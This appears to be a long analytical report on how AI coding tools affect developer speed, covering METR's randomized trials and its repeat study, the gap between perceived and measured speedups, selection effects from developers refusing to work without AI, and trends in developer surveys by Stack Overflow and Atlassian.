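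The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if AI had no effect, they would still have overestimated the speedup by 20 percentage points.

Inexperience with Cursor doesn't clearly explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they showed a similar slowdown, and METR found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and with his tasks included, the speedup among the most experienced users fell to about zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

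AI might also have led developers to do more work on each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than those who said it hadn't, whereas they would have slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

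Some developers may have held back unfinished tasks because they couldn't use AI on them. When Becker and colleagues looked only at developers who had completed all their assigned tasks, they still found a 21% slowdown. They couldn't rule out that heavy AI users had stayed away from the study.

The researchers largely agree with the critics about familiar code. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they already knew well, and developers said it helped most with tasks that were new to them. The researchers expressly leave open the possibility that AI greatly speeds up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected better models to help in the setting they had studied. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already write the core of many of the code changes in the study on their own, though they usually left out tests or documentation.

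Those better models have since arrived, with time horizons many times as long. The 19% slowdown comes from experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, so it is very weak evidence of how much AI slows down or speeds up developers today.

### Does the gap persist with newer tools?

Developers can overestimate AI's help as easily when it speeds them up as when it doesn't. If an agent cuts a 100-minute task to 60 minutes and the developer believes it took 30, she thinks she saved 70% of the time when she saved 40%, a perception gap of 30 percentage points. The end of the slowdown therefore wouldn't by itself mean that developers had become better at judging AI's effect on their speed.

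METR's late-2025 repeat study pointed towards a speedup, but so many developers declined to take part or withheld tasks that METR couldn't reliably measure its size. Nobody can therefore calculate the gap between the actual speedup and developers' estimates of it. Some participants claimed very large speedups, but METR warned that such estimates can be quite unreliable.

Coding agents also make it harder to define how long a task took. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task, works on something else for 40 minutes and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. She could reasonably log 15 minutes or 55. Several developers in the repeat study told METR that they struggled with this. Part of any gap between perceived and measured time may now come from people counting time differently.

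*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers at one company, shows how much a question about time can leave out. The survey asked how many hours respondents had saved or lost by using their own AI tool in the past week. The answers didn't include time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material, or mental strain, which 31% of technical users said had risen because of agents and 51% said had fallen. Respondents also often used agents for work they would otherwise have put off, and "time saved" has no clear meaning for that work because they wouldn't have spent the time without the agent.

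Recent experiments by Yu and colleagues, with 2,691 participants in all, show that METR's developers weren't alone in overestimating how much time AI saves. People expected the chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task, and it saved only 7.5. They accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, but with AI they expected to need only half the time they actually did. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds on average. On the easiest tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower.

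People expected far less from human help, predicting that another participant's assistance would save about 11 seconds. So they weren't simply optimistic about handing work to someone else. But the predictions came from people who hadn't done the tasks, so METR's exit survey is still the better evidence on how people judge work they have finished.

### When people guessed too low

In the best-known early trial, developers underestimated how much AI sped them up. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. On average, participants estimated that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%.

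This underestimate is uncertain. Only 35 developers completed both the task and the survey, and the 35% is an average over both groups, so it includes people who had just done the task without Copilot. The estimate and the measured effect are also in different units. Getting 35% more done per hour means needing 26% less time for the same work, so participants underestimated the saving by 30 percentage points if they meant output per hour, or 21 if they meant time saved. The measured effect is also imprecise, with a range of 21% to 89% according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

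That paper attributes the contrast with METR's trial to the complexity of the work, arguing that AI can exceed people's expectations on simple, well-defined tasks. The explanation is plausible for coding, but Yu and colleagues' tasks were even simpler, and people expected far too much of AI on them. The two trials also differed in their participants, tools and questions, so their results aren't enough to tell which difference mattered.

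Later trials of coding assistants mostly found smaller effects. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Three field experiments by Cui and colleagues found that Copilot raised output by 26%. The 2026 review *Vibe Coding* notes that every extension of the original 55% result to a broader population found a smaller effect, yet 55% became the most repeated productivity number in the literature. Developers and experts who had heard it many times may have let it influence their forecasts for METR.

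### Feeling more productive without a measured gain

Some workplace studies report how developers felt but don't measure their speedup. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of Copilot to more than 400 developers at a business data company. Satisfaction was 72%, and most developers thought they finished tasks faster. They accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions on average, but acceptance rate doesn't measure how long tasks took, so we can't tell whether the developers judged their gains correctly.

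*Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 Copilot users with 14 non-users, using records of two years of activity in 703 code repositories at NAV IT, part of the Norwegian public sector. The users were more active than the non-users, but they had been more active before they got Copilot too. According to *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026), the users' activity didn't rise significantly after they adopted the tool, although they reported feeling more productive.

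A survey alone would have made Copilot look like a success, as would a simple comparison of users with non-users. But the result doesn't prove that the developers were wrong. With only 25 users, the study could have missed a moderate rise in activity. Stray and colleagues counted commits (saved sets of changes) and lines of code, and a developer can solve harder problems or finish earlier without producing more of either.

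The same pattern appears across the wider literature. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) screened several thousand papers and selected 45 that reported how AI coding assistants affected developers' productivity or related outcomes, such as satisfaction. Results based on opinion were largely positive, while many more of the objective and statistically tested results were neutral or negative.

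Part of this difference may come from the methods. A survey in which most people say they work faster counts as positive, while a small experiment with an equally favourable average may count as neutral because it can't rule out chance. The perceived and objective results also come largely from different studies, with different people and tasks. The review found 187 separate measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used five of them. Wittig and colleagues considered the studies too varied to combine into an average effect. The review supports the view that opinions tend to be rosier than measurements, but it doesn't estimate the size of the gap.

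### Can a forecaster correct for the gap?

Three of these studies put a number on both sides of the comparison:

| Study | Perceived or expected change in time | Measured change in time | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, asked after the work | 20% less | 19% more | 39 points too optimistic |
| Peng and colleagues, asked after the work | 26% to 35% less | 56% less | 21 to 30 points too pessimistic |
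| Yu and colleagues, asked before the work | about 57% less | 8% less | about 49 points too optimistic |

The gap between perceived and measured speedup varies in size, and its direction is uncertain. Overestimation seems more common, especially when the NAV and systematic review results are included, but the one clear exception is a controlled trial that measured a large speedup.

Subtracting METR's 39 points from every reported speedup would give a badly wrong result for the Copilot trial. The participants' guess of 35% would become a slowdown of 4%, when the true effect was a saving of more than half the time. The correction is imprecise even for METR's own developers. If their average estimate is taken as exact, the gap between it and the measured effect could be anywhere from 22 to 59 points, given the interval for that effect.

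People may have a general idea of how much AI helps and give estimates close to it, regardless of how much it helped them. Developers' estimates in the two coding trials ranged only from 20% to 35%, while the measured effects ranged from a 19% slowdown to a 56% time saving. If people do estimate this way, they would overestimate how much weak tools help and underestimate how much strong ones do. Reported speedups would then rise more slowly than real ones, which would make sentiment a less reliable way to follow AI progress. This is only a guess, because there are so few studies.

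In METR's data, developers were wrong about AI's average effect but had some sense of where it would help. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest time savings (at least 33%), and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. The groups were small, so this is suggestive at best. If it holds up, developers' opinions about which tasks suit AI deserve more trust than their estimates of how much time it saves.

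For a forecaster tracking progress, the size of the gap matters less than whether it stays the same. If developers always overestimated by 39 points, a rise in the average reported saving from 20% to 40% would still reflect a real improvement of 20 points. But if the gap had widened by 20 points in the meantime, perhaps because the new tools were more pleasant to use, the same rise would reflect no improvement. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure perceived and actual speed repeatedly, with comparable developers and tasks. METR tried to do this in late 2025 but had difficulty because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

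## What does it show when developers refuse to work without AI?

METR began its repeat experiment in August 2025 to measure how AI's effect on developers' speed was changing. In February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents the data anyway and explains what went wrong. Forecasters can therefore consider both the flawed measurements and the refusals as evidence.

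### The repeat experiment

METR reused the design of its early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. In that trial, AI slowed developers by 19%. Ten of the original 16 developers came back and 47 new ones joined. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new developers' projects were more varied and included smaller and less mature ones. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

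The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

The change since early 2025 is harder to attribute to chance. Developers went from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less. If AI's effect had stayed the same, a change that large would happen by chance only about one time in forty, judging from the two published confidence intervals. But six of the original developers didn't return, so some of the change may come from who took part.

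METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. After posts presented the 18% figure as a new finding, Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR had not claimed this.

### Which way the distortions point

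The main problems were selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Developers who expect AI to help them a great deal are the most likely to avoid a trial that may randomly assign them to work without it. If their expectations are right, the trial loses the people AI helps most and underestimates the average speedup. The lower pay probably drove some developers away too, but METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI mattered more.

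Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Holding back these tasks also makes the measured speedup too small, if the developers were right about which tasks AI would speed up.

When developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can greatly underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose developers have 100 tasks that all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 70 of them and by 70% on the other 30. Across all 100 tasks, AI saves 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 70% = 28% of the time. If the developers withhold those 30 tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because METR can only randomize the tasks it receives.

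If a better model cuts the time for 20 more tasks to 30% of what it was, the true saving rises to 40%. But if developers also withhold those tasks, the trial still measures 10%, and a forecaster relying on it would see no progress.

METR's error may be much smaller than in this example. Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks, but each may have withheld only a few. METR believes that selection affected a minority of both developers and tasks.

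Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. This probably hides some of AI's benefit too. For example, a developer might expect two tasks to take two hours each by hand, then finish one in that time but give up on the other because it needs six. Only the two-hour task would count toward the average time without AI, though she might have finished both with AI. But METR doesn't report which tasks developers abandoned, and if they gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, the average wouldn't shift in this way.

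Uncertainty over how to log time spent with agents could distort the result in either direction. Developers who count all the time an agent is running, even while they work on something else, make AI look slower than it is. Those who log only their active minutes may leave out the time it takes to switch between tasks, which makes AI look faster than it is.

An analysis by METR (2026) suggests that the trials may also have understated AI's effect because they assigned tasks one at a time. METR examined how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The person with the largest estimated time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5.

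Developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The completion times understate AI's benefit if developers wrote more with it, and overstate the benefit if they did less thorough work. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound overall, but that depends on whether the missing developers and tasks are the ones where AI helps most.

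### Is refusal evidence of a real benefit?

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people value from what they choose rather than what they say. Turning down paid work is stronger evidence that a developer values AI than telling a survey how much salary she would give up to keep it, because she loses real money by refusing. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly applies this reasoning to the refusals METR encountered, calling them "a signal about where we are" rather than a failure of method. Bowley instead describes the developers as so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. The refusals fit both descriptions, but a developer can rely on a tool even if it saves her very little time.

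How much the choice reveals depends on what it cost. Consider a developer who would do a task anyway and cares only about time and money. The task takes her a hours with AI and n hours without, METR pays p dollars an hour, and an hour of her time is worth v dollars. If she submits the task, a coin flip decides whether she works a hours or n hours, so she expects to earn p(a + n)/2. She also expects to spend (n − a)/2 more hours than if she had kept the task to herself and used AI. She therefore withholds it when

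v(n − a) > p(n + a)

If a developer's time is worth $100 an hour and METR pays $50, she withholds every task on which she expects AI to save more than two thirds of the time. If METR pays $150, she submits everything, because the pay more than covers any extra hours. The cut from $150 to $50 could therefore have caused refusals even if AI had not improved. The developer who compared two hours with 20 would have had reason to withhold the task at $50 an hour if his time was worth more than about $61 an hour. At $150, his time would have had to be worth more than about $183.

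The calculation also shows that refusal depends on how long a developer expects the task to take with and without AI. She may know from experience that AI finishes such tasks in two hours, but the 20 hours without it are a guess. Developers may also prefer AI when it saves them no time. Most developers in the early-2025 trial kept using Cursor afterward, although AI had slowed them down on average.

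Developers' comments to METR suggest that comfort mattered as well as speed. One was torn about returning because they really liked using AI. Another compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison implies that walking is much slower, but also that the habit of riding had made it unpleasant.

Developers may also lose skill. If a developer lets an agent write her code for a year, and a job that used to take her 10 hours by hand now takes 15, AI saves her more time than before even if the agent hasn't improved. Her refusal to work without it would be rational, but it wouldn't be evidence of a capability gain. METR's results don't separate this effect from real improvement in the tools.

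Refusal is still better evidence than praise. It is hard to believe that so many experienced developers would have turned down money, or withheld tasks they could have been paid for, if the tools gave them nothing. But part of the benefit may have been that the tools made work easier, and the number of refusals doesn't show how large any speedup was. Changes in the refusal rate at constant pay would be useful for tracking progress, but METR lost that comparison when it cut its pay rate. Offering different developers different rates for the same work would at least separate the effect of pay from other factors.

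### Do developers know where AI helps?

METR's lower bound and the revealed-preference argument both assume that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. The published data allow a partial test of this assumption, because developers forecast how long each submitted task would take with and without AI before they knew whether they would be allowed to use it.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) divides the tasks into two groups using these forecasts. AI reduced working time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The forecasts therefore seem somewhat informative, as they did in early 2025.

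This is weak support. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals. The cutoff also favours long tasks. A ten-hour task that a developer expects AI to cut to nine hours goes in the high-benefit group, but a 90-minute task she expects it to cut to 40 minutes doesn't, although the expected proportional saving is much larger.

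TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls extreme estimates towards the average to reduce the influence of luck. The largest estimated time saving was 25%. That is far below the savings some participants claimed, but the developers who benefited most may never have joined the study.

To see how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This gave a time saving of 20%. TFD presents the estimate as rough and deliberately tilted towards large effects. It can't correct for selection, because the missing cases may be unlike any in the sample. Every task in the high-benefit group was one a developer had been willing to risk doing by hand, so METR's data leaves out the kind of task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without.

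The reanalysis gives some reason to trust developers about where AI helps, but no reason to trust the size of the savings they report. If the withheld tasks were like the high-benefit tasks in the data, adding them would barely change METR's result. The true saving could be very large only if the withheld tasks differed sharply from everything developers submitted. That is possible, but these data can't confirm it.

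### Measuring without a no-AI group

Bowley doubts that anyone can still run an effective controlled experiment when everyone uses AI. METR has proposed several ways around the problem, including shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for half of her work over several months might do so for a few days. Higher pay could also help, since in the calculation above nobody withholds a task once the pay exceeds what her time is worth. But short experiments would reveal less about long projects, where agents may make the most difference.

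METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either always with AI or never. Nobody would then have a reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. The result would also depend more on chance, because developers differ greatly in how fast they work and, with 57 participants, METR would be comparing about 28 people with 29.

METR also plans to use questionnaires, which need no control group but still depend on people's guesses about work without AI.

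Observational data can be used to estimate time savings without asking developers to work without AI or fill in questionnaires. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven staff members and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. It divided that estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across people.

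METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. People use agents where they expect them to work well, and they sometimes take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of one person's work, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The language model also tended to estimate longer times than people did. Self-reports are often too high, but when several staff members estimated their own speedup, every answer was below the figure from the supposedly more objective transcript method.

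Epoch AI had the same problem when it estimated the human effort behind code written with AI. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different, so the estimate is again only an upper limit on the time saved. Other observational studies measure developers' output, and their results vary widely. The literature review in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists large early gains that faded within months, a study that found no effect, and increases of up to 40% in merged pull requests.

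METR's remaining proposals are to keep building tests of what agents can do alone and to give everyone the same fixed task. It has since tried a version of the fixed task in which nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

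This design suits a forecaster because it compares one model with another, and the person using the model has no reason to refuse. But the speedup depends on where on the curve it is measured. If a script improves little after the first few hours, even a slightly better model can reach the old eight-hour result much sooner. The pilot also used a single task with an easily measured goal, which is the kind of work AI companies can most readily target with reinforcement learning.

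Fixed tasks also don't show whether developers get more done in their own jobs, a limitation that *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out in earlier studies of different models. Without a no-AI group, METR can't tell how much either model helps compared with working alone. It could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results. Two successive gains of 1.8 times would make people about 3.2 times as fast as with Opus 4.6, but any error in one comparison would carry over into all later totals.

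## Do developer surveys rise and fall with capability?

Surveys need no control group, and some companies repeat them every year, so a forecaster can compare the answers with benchmark scores from the same period. Measured capability has risen every year since 2023, and faster recently. Developers' answers have gone up on some questions and down on others.

### What a survey answer measures

Developer surveys ask how often people use AI, whether they view it favourably, whether they trust its output and how much more productive it makes them. A better model won't necessarily move all these answers in the same direction. A developer might use AI more because it has improved, but trust it less because she judges its reliability on the tasks she gives it, and those are now harder. Her opinion of AI may also depend on its price or on how her employer introduced it. If she says it makes her twice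 as productive, she is relying on an estimate of what she would have done without it.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, mainly about productivity. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR found them through GitHub, university directories, X and its staff's contacts. Few of the people it emailed replied, though far more of its staff and their acquaintances did. It paid about 70% of respondents, $200 on average. Respondents had been programming for an average of 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months, and half regularly used Claude Code. People with a strong interest in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the results are weak evidence about developers in general.

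METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as what the respondent, her team or her managers would find valuable. For the first value question, METR asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. For the second, it asked how many copies of her, with the same skills but no AI, her team would have to hire to replace her. For the third, it asked for a fraction of the value, worded so that the reciprocal should roughly match the answer in months. The median for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording, well below the median of 3 times for speed.

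METR explains the difference with the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose it takes her four hours of a 40-hour week and would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, without AI. If AI makes no difference to her other 36 hours, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, so her speed uplift is 3.9. But without AI, she would have skipped the website and done four more hours of research. If the website is worth as much to her as six hours of research, AI has raised the value of her week from 40 hours' worth to 42, a gain of 5%.

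METR expected many cases like this one and was surprised that the speed and value answers didn't differ more. Some respondents may still have been thinking about speed when they answered the questions about value, which METR suspects is common.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. In the year to March 2026, the estimate rose by about half, while the best measured time horizon grew roughly twelvefold. We can't infer capability from these answers because nobody knows how estimated uplift translates into capability.

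The March 2025 estimate is also hard to accept as a measurement. METR notes that it roughly matches what developers in its early-2025 trial believed about their speed, but those developers had actually become slower. The survey respondents may have correctly remembered how AI seemed at the time, but that doesn't show how much it helped.

### How believable are the answers?

METR checked whether respondents contradicted themselves. It gave points for suspicious answers, such as estimates in months and in copies that differed by a factor of three or more, or a value estimate that implied a gain when the speed estimate implied a loss. It then removed 10 of 359 respondents. About a third of respondents had no suspicious answers. The most common problem was shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. The three value estimates were moderately correlated, but answers to the fraction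 question didn't match those in months as closely as METR had intended.

Most of the main results stay the same under stricter or looser filters. The median for speed is less stable, so the threefold figure deserves less weight than the value estimates. More importantly, a respondent who wrongly believes that AI has doubled the value of her work can still answer every question consistently.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. They knew about the perception gap, which may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious. AI may also help less with their work, or they may have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR weakly favors the view that knowing about the gap made its staff more accurate, in which case most other respondents overestimated their gains. The survey can't establish which explanation is right, but telling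 a random half of respondents about the gap before they answered would at least show how much that knowledge changes the answers.

METR also examined the seven people who reported an uplift of ten times or more on at least two value questions. Two had published work made with AI, and METR was confident that both had overstated its value. Two more described achievements that METR doubted agents could manage. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. Extreme claims are more likely than others to be errors, so these cases don't show that the typical respondent exaggerated as much.

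METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. This is consistent with METR's lowest median for value, because someone whose work is 1.4 times as valuable with AI would lose 1 − 1/1.4, or 29%, of that value without it. If AI doubled the value of their work, they would lose 50%.

METR considers this evidence weak. It used an AI model to estimate salaries from respondents' employers and locations, and by those estimates some people would have given up more than they earned. An employee also has little reason to pay for a tool whose benefits go mostly to her employer.

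### Four years of Stack Overflow surveys

METR's survey has run only once, so its account of change depends on what respondents remember. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked developers about AI tools every year since 2023. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) collects many of the older figures, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) adds the latest, from about 31,000 respondents in 169 countries. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) puts the share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools before 2025 at over 70%.

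| Year | Use AI tools | Favourable view of AI tools | Trust AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | over 70% | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 49% (students only) |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 31% |
| 2026 | 73% of those with coding assistants or agents use them daily | 62% | 87% (new answer options) |

Use rose together with capability from 2023 to 2025, by 18 points in the first year and 17 in the second. This is weak evidence of a connection, because the use of almost any successful new product grows for years. Growth in use also didn't speed up, even though the time horizon had begun to double faster. The measure now has little room to rise. DX (2026), a company that measures the productivity of software teams, describes adoption among developers as approaching 100% and says it has been above 90% since early 2026.

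The 2026 survey's figure for AI use may not be comparable with those from earlier years. The survey's overview states that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. But Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) describes what seems to be the same breakdown of hours as covering only daily users. If so, the 80% is a share of daily users, not of all respondents.

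Developers' opinion fell sharply and then barely moved over two periods in which capability rose by similar amounts. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of developers with a favourable view fell by 12 points, and the unfavourable share rose from 6% to 20%. In roughly the same period, the best models gained about 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gained about as much again between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the favourable share rose by only two points and the unfavourable share rose to about 22%. The favourable share minus the unfavourable share was 66 points in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 41 in 2026.

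The trust figures can't show a trend because Stack Overflow changed the possible answers between 2025 and 2026. It describes the change from 31% to 87% as a huge increase, but the 87% includes 48% who trust AI when they can easily verify its output and 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. A developer who distrusted AI in 2025 could honestly have chosen either answer. The remaining 23% trust AI for many tasks, including or excluding important decisions. Trust either nearly tripled or fell by a quarter, depending on which answers count as trust.

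Students' trust appeared to fall earlier, from 49% in 2024 to 37% in 2025. But the 2025 survey was the first to offer a neutral answer, and some students who would have expressed mild trust may have chosen it instead.

Stack Overflow's surveys show the clearest rise in their question about agents. In 2025, 31% of respondents used them, and in a smaller survey in April 2026, 59% did. This fits with agents becoming more capable. But daily users and people in senior roles accounted for much of the use in the smaller survey, so part of the increase may come from who answered.

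### Why did reported time savings collapse?

A survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams, found a much larger drop. In 2025, 68% of developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. In 2026, the share was 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell From 68%* (2026), and 25% according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026). If time savings tracked capability, the share should have risen.

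Atlassian's 2025 figure for time saved with AI was suspiciously high. *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) describes an online survey of 3,500 people in six countries in March 2025, half of them managers. Only 1% of developers reported saving less than four hours a week. In Stack Overflow's survey that year, fewer than half of the respondents used AI daily, and 16% had no plans to use it. Atlassian's respondents must have been unusually heavy users of AI or unusually generous in estimating the time it saved them.

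The 2026 sample had just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders, according to Inside IT, so leaders made up roughly a quarter of the total instead of half. Inside IT reports the result as savings of at least ten hours but doesn't give the wording of the question. The two results may therefore not be comparable. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the difference, though, because with samples of this size it would rarely shift either percentage by more than about three points.

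Atlassian had already changed its question once. In 2024, it asked how helpful AI was for productivity, and 30% of respondents answered "not at all". Atlassian compares the 68% with the 54% who found AI slightly or moderately helpful the year before, and calls the difference a significant jump. But the questions differ too much for the comparison to measure change.

If the fall from 68% to 26% is at least partly real, it may reflect new work that AI creates. In 2026, 87% of the professionals agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, but 65% reported extra effort to review AI-generated code. Suppose a developer saved 11 hours a week in 2025 and spent no extra time on review. In 2026 her agent saves her 15 hours of writing, but she spends six hours checking the results. She now reports saving nine hours and no longer counts among those who save more than ten, even though the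 agent saves her more writing time than before. Because the published figure counts only people above a cutoff, small changes in many people's estimates can change it a lot.

The reported savings could also have fallen because developers became more realistic. If they reported saving 14 hours in 2025 when they saved none, and eight hours in 2026 when they saved six, reported savings would have fallen even though actual savings rose.

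Developers also complained about friction, everything that slows work down between an idea and a finished product. Inside IT reports that 72% found more friction than before AI, while InfoQ reports that 28% found noticeably less. Since these figures add up to 100%, the 72% may include people who noticed no change.

Other data contradict the decline. According to DX, which Atlassian owns, developers report saving more time with AI every quarter. The two surveys may differ in their questions and respondents, but two forecasters who each knew only one of them would have come to opposite conclusions.

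### What happens when the same people answer twice?

Stack Overflow and Atlassian survey different people each year, so a change in the results may come from a change in the respondents. To avoid this, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and invited the same people back in April 2025. Of the 158 eligible engineers who answered the first survey, 95 answered again. All of them used AI coding assistants, most often GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and many lived in New Zealand.

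On both occasions, the engineers thought AI had made them more productive, but its effect on their experience of the work got worse, especially on concentration and mental effort. They also felt that their work had shifted from writing code towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe measured this balance by having each kind of work rated on a five-point scale, then subtracting the average for designing, writing and refactoring from the average for reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The share who named maintainability as their main concern rose from 3% to 19%, while the share who named quality fell from 44% to 36%.

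These answers suggest how the same tool can get better and more tiresome. At the pace of those years, the best models' time horizon roughly doubled in the six months between the surveys. The engineers viewed their productivity positively both times, but their view of the experience declined. Vella and Blincoe call this combination of higher reported productivity and a worse experience a paradox. The trend a forecaster sees could therefore depend on which survey question they choose.

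The productivity question was poorly suited to detecting further gains because its scale could saturate, as a benchmark can. Engineers compared their productivity with the time before they used AI, on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". Anyone who chose the top answer in October 2024 could not report an improvement in April 2025. Vella and Blincoe point out a similar limit in the answers about writing code, where 81% had already said in the first survey that they spent less time on it.

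Even this study lost some engineers between rounds. They resembled those who stayed in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size and country, but engineers who had grown tired of AI may have been less willing to answer another survey about it. Both rounds also took place before developers changed their minds about agents in late 2025, so the study can't show whether the same people reversed their opinions.

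### Why might opinion fall while capability rises?

Rising expectations are the most obvious explanation. A developer who was delighted in 2023 when AI completed a function may be annoyed in 2025 when it fixes most of a bug and breaks something else. Vella and Blincoe note that most developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey were frustrated by answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Chan and colleagues warn that novelty can inflate reported gains at first, and that people may later understate them as they get used to the tools. None of these surveys asked developers what they had expected, so the size of this effect is unknown.

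Developers may also give better tools harder work. Suppose a developer gives an assistant only easy tasks, and it succeeds on 90% of them. A new model succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, so she starts giving it equal numbers of each. The overall success rate she sees drops to 77.5%, although the new model is better than the old one at both. Stack Overflow's results for students are consistent with this. The share who rated AI favourably on complex work fell from 42% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, while the share who used AI rose from 63% to 73%. But the results don't show whether the students were trying harder tasks.

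Changes in who uses AI could account for the small rise in favourable opinion between 2025 and 2026. In 2026, 71% of daily users held a favourable view, compared with 62% of all respondents. If daily users made up 60% of respondents that year, up from 47% in 2025, then about 48% of everyone else held a favourable view. Had both groups held the same views in 2025, the total would have been 59%, close to the 60% that Stack Overflow found. The 60% share of daily users is a guess, but the example shows that the total could have risen without either group thinking better of AI. Some people may have become daily users because the tools had improved, so such a rise could still reflect capability indirectly.

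Newcomers are a poor explanation for the earlier fall. The share of developers using AI rose from 62% to 79% between 2024 and 2025, so newcomers made up about a fifth of users. If earlier users had kept their views, only 15% of newcomers could have been favourable, even assuming that only users answered the question. That seems too low, so many earlier users probably changed their minds.

The respondents may have changed in other ways. The share working in one-person organisations rose from 4% to 10% between 2025 and 2026. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents are helping people run companies alone, but the survey may also have reached a different mix of developers. Fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the question about their view of AI.

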